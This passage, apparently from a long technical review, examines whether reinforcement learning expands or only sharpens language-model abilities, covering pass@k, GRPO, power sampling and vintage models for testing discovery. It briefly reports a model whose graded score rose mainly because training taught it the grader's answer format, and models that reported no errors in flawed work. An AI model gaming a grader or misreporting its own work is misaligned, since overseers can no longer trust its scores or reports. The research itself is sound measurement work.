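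The method also worked with people, though less often. Trained on recordings of human novices, it beat the best of them in three of five games. In a separate test, paid workers watched videos of the computer player's demonstrations and ranked them. They ordered 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and the method still outperformed the computer player in five of the eight games.

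The demonstrations were weak, which left plenty of room for improvement, but no other method in this group exceeded the best of its data so clearly. Score conditioning did so only occasionally, and the skill vector and contrastive decoding have only been shown to help a model make better use of what it had already learned. The result supports Sutskever's premise that the direction from worse to better examples can be followed past the best one, but not his premise that a prompt is enough to do so, because the player needed a ranking of the demonstrations and 50 million frames of practice in each game.

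## Verifiers and reinforcement learning: sharper sampling or new ability

In those games, the player learned from a reward that a network had inferred from rankings. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. A proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps, and a test suite runs a program and compares its output with the correct output. Verifiers like these provide a signal of whether an answer is correct, which the pretraining loss lacks. A proof checker accepts a valid proof that nobody has written before and rejects a mistake that most people make.

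### Sample, check, keep

The simplest way to use a verifier is to have the model write many answers, check each one and keep those that pass. The model's weights stay the same, but the answers kept no longer follow its distribution. If a fraction p of the model's answers are correct, discarding the others adds log₂(1/p) bits of information, which come from the verifier, not from the training text. For a model that is right once in 256 attempts, that is 8 bits.

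A verifier can pick out a correct answer even when most answers share the same mistake and a majority vote would fail. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, the most common of 16 answers was correct on 17% of the problems, but at least one of the 16 was correct on 30%, which is what a perfect verifier would have scored.

Few test suites are perfect, and their flaws matter most when correct programs are rare. If 1% of a model's programs are correct, and a test suite passes all of those and 1% of the incorrect ones, about half of the programs it passes are incorrect.

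### What pass@k measures

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers don't know p, so they draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The usual estimate, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2021 for a model that writes code, is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

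The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Replacing p with c/n in the simpler formula would give 44%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the estimator above is unbiased, meaning it is right on average.

A high pass@k can hide very poor reliability. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Averaging pass@k over a benchmark's problems hides even more about reliability. For example, one model might always solve half of the problems on a test and never solve the others, while a second has a 1% chance on every problem. The first scores 50% at every k. The second scores 1% at k = 1, overtakes the first at k = 69 and reaches 92% at k = 256. The second model is more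 useful to someone who can check 256 answers, but the first is better when a single answer has to be right.

### Learning from the checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the checks to change the weights. In the most common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes a group of G answers to each training problem, and the verifier gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0. The training program then computes an *advantage* for each answer, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

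$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group, σᵣ is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

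Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when every attempt at a problem fails, the verifier's judgements don't change the weights. All the rewards are 0, so their average and every advantage are also 0. The same happens when every attempt succeeds, but then the model has nothing left to learn. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer.

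So the problems that would best show a new ability provide almost no training signal. The model may still improve on them, because it uses the same weights for every problem and practice on easier ones may carry over, but this has to be tested.

### The case for sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew and sometimes overtook them. They also found that the trained models' reasoning was already highly probable under the base model. They concluded that the training mostly makes sampling more efficient and does not widen the range of problems a model can solve. This is *sharpening*, as opposed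 to *expansion*, where training makes a model solve problems that its base model practically never solves.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced the pattern in October 2026. They drew 512 answers per problem from each model on the 120 AIME problems, and estimated pass@k for two sizes of Qwen3:

| k | 4B base | 4B after training | 8B base | 8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
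| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

At k = 256, the base models are ahead by less than one problem in one comparison and less than two in the other, so the crossing could be chance. The narrowing is much clearer, since an advantage of more than nine percentage points at one attempt had disappeared by 256 attempts.

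In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 problems from GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly under greedy decoding but correctly after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 at least once when they drew 64 samples per problem.

This result is less striking given that the base model was right in 23.5% of single samples on these problems and had solved 91% of them within 16 samples. Greedy decoding makes only one attempt, so its failures will include many problems that a model can nearly do. The experiment shows that this training run mostly fixed near misses, but hardly any of the experiment's problems could have revealed an expansion of the model's abilities.

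Du and colleagues also found that part of the measured gain had little to do with mathematics. They tested a similar model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a grading program that accepted only answers inside a particular wrapper. A short run of reinforcement learning raised the score from 5.0% to 17.5%, mainly because the model used the wrapper more often. The model scored 19.2% without this training when they strengthened the few internal features that the training had amplified, most of which related to layout. A further 2,000 training steps did improve the model's mathematics, raising its accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

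Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) is the smallest of these studies and has the strongest conclusion: "RL sharpens. It does not expand". Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 30 mathematics problems before and after training. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. But that fall is a difference of one problem, from 20 solved to 19.

The stronger evidence is that the trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve. But if training had given it a one-in-four chance of solving each of them, it would still have failed on all ten about 6% of the time. Verma acknowledges that the sample is small and that the result may hold only for this training recipe, but cancelled a planned longer run because of it.

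### Sharpening without a verifier

If reinforcement learning only makes probable answers more probable, a program should be able to get the same effect from the base model without any rewards. Karan and Du designed power sampling to do this. It aims to draw each whole answer x in proportion to its base-model probability raised to a power α, usually 4:

$$p_{\text{pow}}(x) \;\propto\; p(x)^{\alpha}$$

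A temperature of 1/α applies the same power to one token at a time. If p(w, z) is the probability of an answer that continues with token w and then the text z, the two methods weight the choice of w as follows:

$$\text{low temperature: } \Big(\sum_z p(w,z)\Big)^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{power sampling: } \sum_z p(w,z)^{\alpha}$$

The order of adding and raising to a power is what separated the two methods in the example of the two openings.

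Karan and Du also reported gains outside mathematics. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 32.9% with ordinary sampling and 57.3% with power sampling. A copy trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems scored 53.7%. These results seem to support the sharpening thesis, but most of the improvement did not depend on looking ahead, since low temperature alone reached 51.2%. The same is true on MATH500, where low temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained.

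#### What power sampling leaves out

Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with a more favourable baseline, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, and with stronger reinforcement learning. On the same 500 problems, power sampling gained 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling, depending on the base model, which was only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy was 71.1% with ordinary sampling, 73.5% with power sampling and 84.4% after reinforcement learning.

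Power sampling did not widen the range of problems solved either. With eight attempts at each, it solved 400 of the 500 problems and ordinary sampling solved 408. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling also raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share that gave no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text is very predictable, so a method that searches for probable text can easily produce it.

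#### Whether the target matters

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, October 2026) shows that existing power samplers fall far short of the power distribution with any realistic amount of computing. In practice, they keep the most probable candidates and discard the rest. A much simpler program, designed to do this directly, wrote 16 answers in parallel, and after every 64 tokens it kept the four most probable and copied them. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0% on MATH500, against 70.6% for a power sampler and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling.

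Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely than any sampler had. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this gave the best results of any method they tried, with 78.4% on MATH500. On Phi-3.5-mini, it did worse than the rough sampler. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it failed entirely because the model's answers became too short to be useful. A short answer usually has a higher probability than a long one, and raising both probabilities to the fourth power increases the ratio between them. The rough samplers had avoided this problem only because they didn't match the power distribution closely.

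With a milder setting, α = 1.5, the instruction-tuned model's pass@k at large k surprisingly rose above its starting level. Sharpening can therefore help a model solve a wider range of problems in a fixed number of attempts, presumably by removing some of the noise that spoils long answers.

#### Probable answers and correct answers

Both kinds of sharpening shift probability among answers that the base model can already write, but they favour different answers. Talwar and colleagues use a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal outcome of training is:

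$$\pi^*(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

When the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, training multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), before rescaling. Power sampling instead favors answers that were already probable, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same popular misconception the other 70%. Power sampling with α = 4 lowers the correct share to about 3%, while ideal training with β = 0.1 raises it above 99.9%. The difference comes from the verifier's information about which answers are correct, which resampling from the base model cannot supply.

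### A few decisions in a long answer

Studies of single tokens help explain why reinforcement learning can look like sharpening. Verma had Qwen3-14B continue 32 mathematics prompts and measured how much training had changed the probability of each of the 2,048 tokens. Almost all of the change occurred where the base model had spread its probability across several possible next tokens. The most affected 5% of tokens accounted for half of the change.

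Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiment, which swapped in the trained model's choices at about 4% of positions, is consistent with this. They then examined which of those choices mattered. The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its accuracy on AIME from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training.

Copying the trained model's other habits did not work. It often wrote "Wait" before checking a step, but when a simple rule inserted "Wait" after formulas in the base model's answers, accuracy fell to 4.5%. On problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row but solved with the swaps, three quarters of the swapped tokens were ordinary words. Training had apparently taught the model which word to choose at a particular point, which is hard to reduce to a rule.

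With 256 attempts per problem (k = 256), the mixture of the two models also did better than expected, solving 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The trained model's own curve therefore understates what it learned, because its choices are more useful when the rest of the text stays as varied as the base model's. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not prove the choices enable reasoning that the base model lacked.

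### The case for expansion

#### Training straight from pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) suspected that sharpening comes from the order of the training stages. Developers usually put instruction tuning, or another round of imitation, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and saved copies along the way. They then trained the copies with reinforcement learning, with imitation of worked solutions, or with one after the other.

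Reinforcement learning helped surprisingly early, raising the GSM8K score of a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%. Both pass@1 and pass@32 rose when reinforcement learning came straight after pretraining, but pass@32 fell slightly when it came after imitation, even though pass@1 still rose. Bansal and colleagues suggest that imitation had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, which left less to discover.

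The effect had limits. Reinforcement learning alone did less well on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the pretraining helped it more than making the model four times larger. With about 23 worked solutions per problem, imitation alone beat reinforcement learning at k = 8 and k = 32. Some runs on the earliest copies did not improve at all, and the results for those copies exclude these runs.

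The order of training probably doesn't explain the disagreement either. Zhang and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from base models, and it still lost its lead at k = 256. Had they stopped at k = 16 or k = 64, they would have seen a sizable gain, as Bansal and colleagues did at k = 32. A test that stops at 32 attempts cannot show whether the curves would have met later.

#### Agents that search

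*KARL* (2026), a Databricks study, reports expansion on a different kind of task, answering questions by searching large collections of documents. The researchers started with GLM 4.5 Air, which had already been through post-training, and trained one version to write reports on biomedical questions. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the better of that version's two attempts scored higher, on average, than the best of 16 attempts by the original model.

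A second version learned to find a person or thing that fits several clues scattered across documents. Before training, the researchers removed every question that the original model had answered correctly in all 16 attempts or in none. After training, the model solved 37.2% of the questions that the original had always failed at least once in 16 attempts, although it had never practised on them. Under the sharpening thesis, such carry-over should be rare.

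The paper does not compare that second figure with the result of sampling the original model again, which would also have solved some of the "unsolved" questions. A model with a 2% chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail 16 times in a row 72% of the time. The result for reports does not have this weakness, so it is the better evidence.

Long tasks may favour expansion because small gains in the reliability of each step compound. Imagine a search that needs 50 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one search in 200, and has an 8% chance of finishing at least one in 16 attempts. At 97% per step, it finishes 22% of searches, and its chance over 16 attempts is 98%. Training has only made each step more reliable, which is sharpening, but the model can now almost always finish within 16 attempts a search that it would usually have failed.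 This may be part of why the search agents improved at every k while models answering short mathematics questions did not.

#### Starting at the edge of ability

Cai and colleagues tried to get around the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. They first sampled each model 256 times per problem to find the limits of its ability. Then they chose ten problems that the model solved only after about 32 attempts, and ten just beyond what it could solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to these 20 problems, then ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the whole cycle three times.

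Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three mathematics tests, this curriculum raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed it by −0.5 points. That average conceals large swings in both directions:

| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
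| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning tripled pass@256 for Qwen3-8B, which the sharpening thesis doesn't predict. But it narrowed the range of problems the Llama model solved, and by much more than Yue and colleagues' account requires.

Reinforcement learning alone cannot explain the curriculum's gain, because the teacher's solutions were new text from a stronger model. Each round used only twenty examples, but they were chosen to be exactly what each model lacked. The starting scores were also oddly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256 attempts, even though its developers had already trained it to reason. Such low scores suggest that a length limit or required format held the models back, and some of the improvement may have come from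 learning to meet it.

### Possible and practically reachable

Much of this disagreement comes from pass@k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the grading program checks only the final number. Random guessing would find the right answer within 256 tries 23% of the time. A model that narrowed the answer to 100 numbers and guessed randomly among them would succeed 92% of the time without solving the problem.

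Varied answers make a lucky guess more likely, and base models' answers are more varied. In 16 attempts at an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave 9.4 different final answers on average, and the trained model gave 8.0. Some of the base model's success at k = 256 is therefore probably luck, though none of these studies measured how much. Cai and colleagues cite other research that graded the reasoning as well as the answer, and its results were more favourable to reinforcement learning. Reports and searches are harder to get right by guessing, which is another reason to take the biomedical result seriously.

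A small k causes the opposite error, making a base model look less capable than it is. If a model fails 16 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 17%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 256 failures, it could still be 1.2%, so neither result shows that the model practically never solves the problem.

Another limitation is that all the models except the search agents have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the training runs were short. Leading developers train much larger models for much longer, so the findings may not carry over to their models. Verma also did not test ProRL, a longer training recipe with more varied tasks, which its developers report expands a model's range.

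These experiments also do not directly test whether a model can surpass the people who wrote its training text, because every problem in AIME, MATH and GSM8K has an answer that its human author already knew. A base model that solves them all within 256 attempts has learned a great deal from prediction, which counts against Sutton's low view of pretraining. But neither that model nor one trained with reinforcement learning to solve them on the first attempt has gone beyond human work.

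A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so what matters in practice is how many attempts it needs to produce a correct answer. Raising that answer's probability from one in a million to one in ten is technically only sharpening, but it cuts the average number of attempts needed from a million to ten. A claim that reinforcement learning did or did not expand a model's abilities therefore means little without a stated number of attempts.

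The formula for ideal training shows how large such a change could be. With β = 0.1, the factor e^(1/β) is about 22,000, so one round would raise a correct answer's probability from one in a million to about 2%. A second round would raise it to 99.8%. Actual training cannot follow the formula that far, because it can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has written it. If the model made eight attempts each time the problem came up, the problem would have to come up about 125,000 times, on average, before the model wrote one correct answer. Training on an easier problem that teaches part of the method, or on one worked solution from a teacher, can eliminate most of those repetitions.

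## Tests with models whose training text stops at a known date

A problem with a known answer can test whether a model goes beyond human work if the model's training text predates the answer. Developers train a *vintage language model* only on text published before a chosen date. Later discoveries should be absent from that text, so developers can check whether the model produces any of them.

Suppose a model's training text stops in 1911 and the test is whether it can discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If the ceiling claim is true, the model will never write better physics than the best physicists of 1911, however often anyone samples it. Skill generalization predicts success with discoveries whose parts different authors had already published, but not with those that needed a new premise. Marcus's view that models fail far from their data suggests they should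 do better on discoveries from the first few years after the cutoff than on those from later decades. Sutskever's view implies that a good enough predictor should reach at least some ideas that no author in the training text had.

A clean success would be much more informative than a failure. Even if every sample fails, the model's success rate may be too low to detect, and a larger model might do better. A small model may also be unable to do the physics already known in 1911, so a fair test would first check that it can solve problems that physicists could solve then.

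A success could also come from knowledge that postdates the cutoff. The training text may contain some of it, which is called *contamination* here, and a single misdated encyclopedia might explain relativity in full. Later training can also introduce it, because developers often turn a base model into a chatbot using a modern model whose training text included the answer. Researchers can give the answer away in the prompt. For example, asking whether a person in a falling lift would feel any weight comes close to stating Einstein's main idea. Researchers can also use hindsight when they select answers. A researcher who reads 1,000 answers and reports only the one that most resembles relativity has added about 10 bits of information, just as a verifier would.

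### The Einstein test

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed this experiment at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he meant it as an indicator of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could reach general relativity by itself.

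The choice of date matters a great deal. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reconstructs Einstein's route in Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*. In 1907, while Einstein was writing a review of special relativity, it occurred to him that acceleration mimics gravity and that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity at all. He later called this the happiest thought of his life. An early form of this equivalence principle appeared in the published review, so a model trained on text up to 1911 could simply read it. The model would still have to recognise that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, which Einstein did in 1912, and find the equations that he published in November 1915:

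$$R_{ik} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_{ik} R = -\kappa\, T_{ik}$$

The left side describes curvature, and the right side describes matter and energy. With a cutoff of 1906, the model would also have to find the equivalence principle.

A grader could easily check a correct answer, because the equations of general relativity must give Newton's law for weak, unchanging fields and must predict the orbit of Mercury, but near misses are harder to score. By 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost the right expression, but they dropped it because they wrongly believed it did not reduce to Newton's law. They instead published a set of ten equations that were more complicated, and Einstein spent two years trying to justify them. A model that wrote the 1913 equations would fail the test even though it had gone well beyond its training text.

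The proposal also does not specify what further training developers may use after training the system on the text. If they added reinforcement learning on physics problems, a success would be weak evidence about what a system can learn from predicting text alone.

### The vintage models built so far

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford described talkie, the largest vintage model they knew of, in *Introducing talkie* (April 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They chose that date because works published before then are out of copyright in the United States.

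In June 2026, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues followed with TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913*. It has 7.24 billion parameters, and its training text contains 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They compared it with talkie and several smaller vintage models, including GPT-1900, which Michael Hla trained on text up to 1900.

To test what the models knew, the researchers asked each one about historical events from Wikipedia's timelines: what each event was and when it happened. A modern language model marked the answers. The table below also gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions on which guessing would score about 25%.

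| Model | Parameters | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 34.5% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 6.2% | 0.1% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% | 0.0% | 23.9% |

The figures for events come from instruction-tuned versions of the models, and those for ARC-Challenge come from base models. None of these models is close to as capable as a physicist in 1911. If one of them fails to find general relativity, its size and training data are enough to explain the failure, so we learn almost nothing about the ceiling claim.

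Some of the weakness is due to the tests. Luo and colleagues rewrote questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, in older prose and with older settings. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

The quality of the old text's transcription also matters. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on text from the web, using the same architecture and amount of computing. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar on basic language understanding and numeracy. Scanning errors probably explain part of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, models trained on automatic transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same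 texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

#### Surprise at later events

Levine and colleagues also looked for signs of foresight. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured talkie's loss per byte on each, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for their own model, while a modern model's loss stayed roughly flat.

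This pattern is consistent with the view that models do worse on text further from their training data. But a description of a moon landing contains words and names that no one used in 1930, so even a model that had predicted space travel would assign it a low probability. The measure is therefore a better test of whether a cutoff worked than of how well a model predicts the future.

#### Programming without computers

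A vintage model can also attempt a task that did not exist when its training text was written. Levine and colleagues gave their vintage models several Python functions as examples in the prompt, then asked them to write new functions for the HumanEval test, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but they improved slowly with scale.

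Every correct program was either a simple one-liner, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. They may be right, since it could have learned the idea from cipher manuals and algebra books, which are much older than computers. But talkie had 100 attempts, and a model that copied the example with one random change would also occasionally produce this answer.

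#### Leaks

It is hard to keep later information out of vintage models. Levine and colleagues describe these models as free of contamination by construction, but they also report that an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get into the training text through misdated documents or through modern introductions and footnotes to old books.

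The low scores for later events in the table are only weak evidence that little later text leaked into the training data. TypewriterLM scored only 6.2% on events before its cutoff, which its training text should have covered well. If it does equally badly on leaked events, a score of 0.1% implies that its training data included text about 1% or 2% of later events. Under a looser marking scheme that ignored the date, it scored 0.6% on later events and talkie scored 0.9%.

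Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way the library's catalogue dates journals and other series. The catalogue may give the year in which a series began, so volumes published decades later passed the date filter. This is a particular problem for the Einstein test because scientific journals are long-running series. A single misdated volume from the 1920s could explain general relativity, and a quiz about wars and treaties would not detect it.

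Further training can also introduce knowledge or habits from after the cutoff date. After tuning talkie on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to judge its answers and another to hold conversations with it. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in modern-style numbered lists. Hla tuned GPT-1900 on answers that a modern model had written freely, so any hint of relativity or quantum theory in the chat version's replies could have come from those answers.

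Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing each answer in their tuning data to use only words from a passage published before 1914, plus a short list of function words. But a modern model still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples. A base model avoids these problems but is harder to question.

Larger vintage models are feasible. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training one comparable to GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the systems that now solve open problems in mathematics.

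### Whether a language model can supply a new premise

Zahavy argues that the result is predictable without building the model. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. In *deduction*, someone who knows that rain wets grass and that it rained concludes that the grass is wet. In *induction*, someone who repeatedly sees wet grass after rain concludes that rain wets grass. In *abduction*, or inference to an explanation, someone who knows that rain wets grass and finds the grass wet supposes that it rained. For Zahavy, abduction includes inventing a new rule when the old ones offer no satisfying explanation.

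His argument then has four steps:

1. Induction needs errors to learn from, and Newton's theory of gravity had almost none.
2. Deduction draws conclusions from premises, so it cannot supply new ones.
3. Einstein therefore needed abduction, and he managed it by imagining what a falling person would feel.
4. Language models have no physical experience to draw on, so they cannot do the same.

For the first step, Zahavy points out that experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's inertia equals the mass on which gravity acts. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A machine that minimised its errors would have had little reason to rebuild the theory of space and time, and might well have added a planet instead.

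This is a good point about machines that fit measurements, but a language model fits text, and the text of the time described problems that the measurements did not show. One was that Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, whereas electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy thinks an AI searching the literature could notice that Maxwell's equations conflict with Newton's absolute time, but says that finding a conflict is different from finding the premise that resolves it. The argument therefore depends on the last two steps.

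The fourth step is the weakest. Even if Einstein used bodily imagination, another method might also have worked. People have written a great deal about falling, and it would take an experiment to find out whether a model can learn enough from those descriptions. Zahavy's paper offers a historical case but doesn't test a language model.

Zahavy thinks that a current language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. The most important of these, the equivalence principle, was in print before 1911. A model could therefore pass Hassabis's Einstein test without refuting Zahavy's main claim. A model whose training text ended in 1906 would refute it by stating the equivalence principle unprompted.

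#### Replies to Zahavy

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) gives a counterexample to the claim about bodily experience. In 1900, Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot body should radiate infinite energy at high frequencies, and Planck's premise removed the infinity. He reached the premise by counting the ways to divide energy among oscillators, without imagining any physical sensation.

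They also summarise two earlier replies. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later found a largely deductive route to Einstein's equations, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. The equations can therefore be derived without the image of a falling person, though Feynman used physics that nobody had in 1911 and already knew the equations he was trying to reach. Farmer argues that some abduction is recognising that two separately developed structures are the same. The equivalence principle may be an example, since it identifies inertial with gravitational mass. If so, discovering it is closer to combining known parts than Zahavy allows, and a model that has read about both kinds of mass might be able to do it.

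Balani and Panda nevertheless agree with Zahavy that language models lack something. They think a system will replace a basic rule only if being wrong costs it something physical, and they write this condition as:

$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{cost}}}{\partial \varepsilon} > 0$$

E_cost is the energy that a computation uses and ε is the size of its error. A language model with fixed weights does not meet the condition, because it uses no more energy to write a false sentence than a true one. The paper cites tests of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as evidence that models are also insensitive to error in other ways. The model's accuracy fell from 100% on established results to 17% on problems far from its training data, while the entropy of its predictions hardly changed.

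The condition is a conjecture that Balani and Panda say they have not tested. Their history doesn't show that Planck's brain used more energy the more wrong classical physics was. It does show that data mattered, since he had a formula that fitted the measurements before he had a theory to explain it. As for entropy, models' probabilities sometimes do track correctness, as they did on BrainBench. The argument also covers only a model with fixed weights working alone. A verifier that rejects wrong answers, or reinforcement learning that makes them less probable, can force a revision however much energy that takes.

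### Hiding the answer from a modern model

Since vintage models are weak, some researchers have instead tried to stop a modern model from recalling the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small test with a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model. The researchers used three historical episodes and constructed two more as controls. In each episode, the model saw two rival explanations and had to say which one reinterpreted the existing theory. One historical episode set Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's theory of the ether.

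In the first condition, the model saw the real names. In the second, the researchers replaced every identifier with a neutral one, and in the third they also withheld the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. They ran each episode 12 times per condition. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Episode | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
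| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed controls | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaves as if it were recalling rather than judging. It attributes the exception, relativity, to a formula that makes the episode recognizable even when the symbols are renamed.

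The controls make this less certain. They were not historical episodes, so the model had no famous outcome to recall, yet disguising them lowered its accuracy more than disguising any of the others. Disguise must therefore have some effect besides blocking recall. Meaningful names may help a model follow an argument, as they help people. The test is a good warning about familiar examples, but with only five episodes and one fairly small model, it is weak evidence about what language models can do. The model also only had to choose between two explanations, which is much easier than thinking of one.

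Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, avoids the problem of recall by changing the physics. Zhang described 10 to 12 everyday observations from an imaginary world and had a model infer the rules, state them precisely and predict what would happen in new situations. In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, called Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

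Across the three models, 6 of 15 runs passed every required stage in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World, the models nearly always predicted the right direction of change, but they often got the size wrong because they reverted to real physics. When Zhang had the models review their own work, they reported no error in at least two thirds of the runs that contained one.

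The six passes in the first world are modest evidence that models can work out a law they have not memorised, although the models had been through much more than pretraining. The failures suggest a difficulty that would also affect the Einstein test. Nearly all the mechanics in a library from 1911 is Newton's, and a model trained on it would have to stop using the most common answer in its training text.

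### How many discoveries the training data allow

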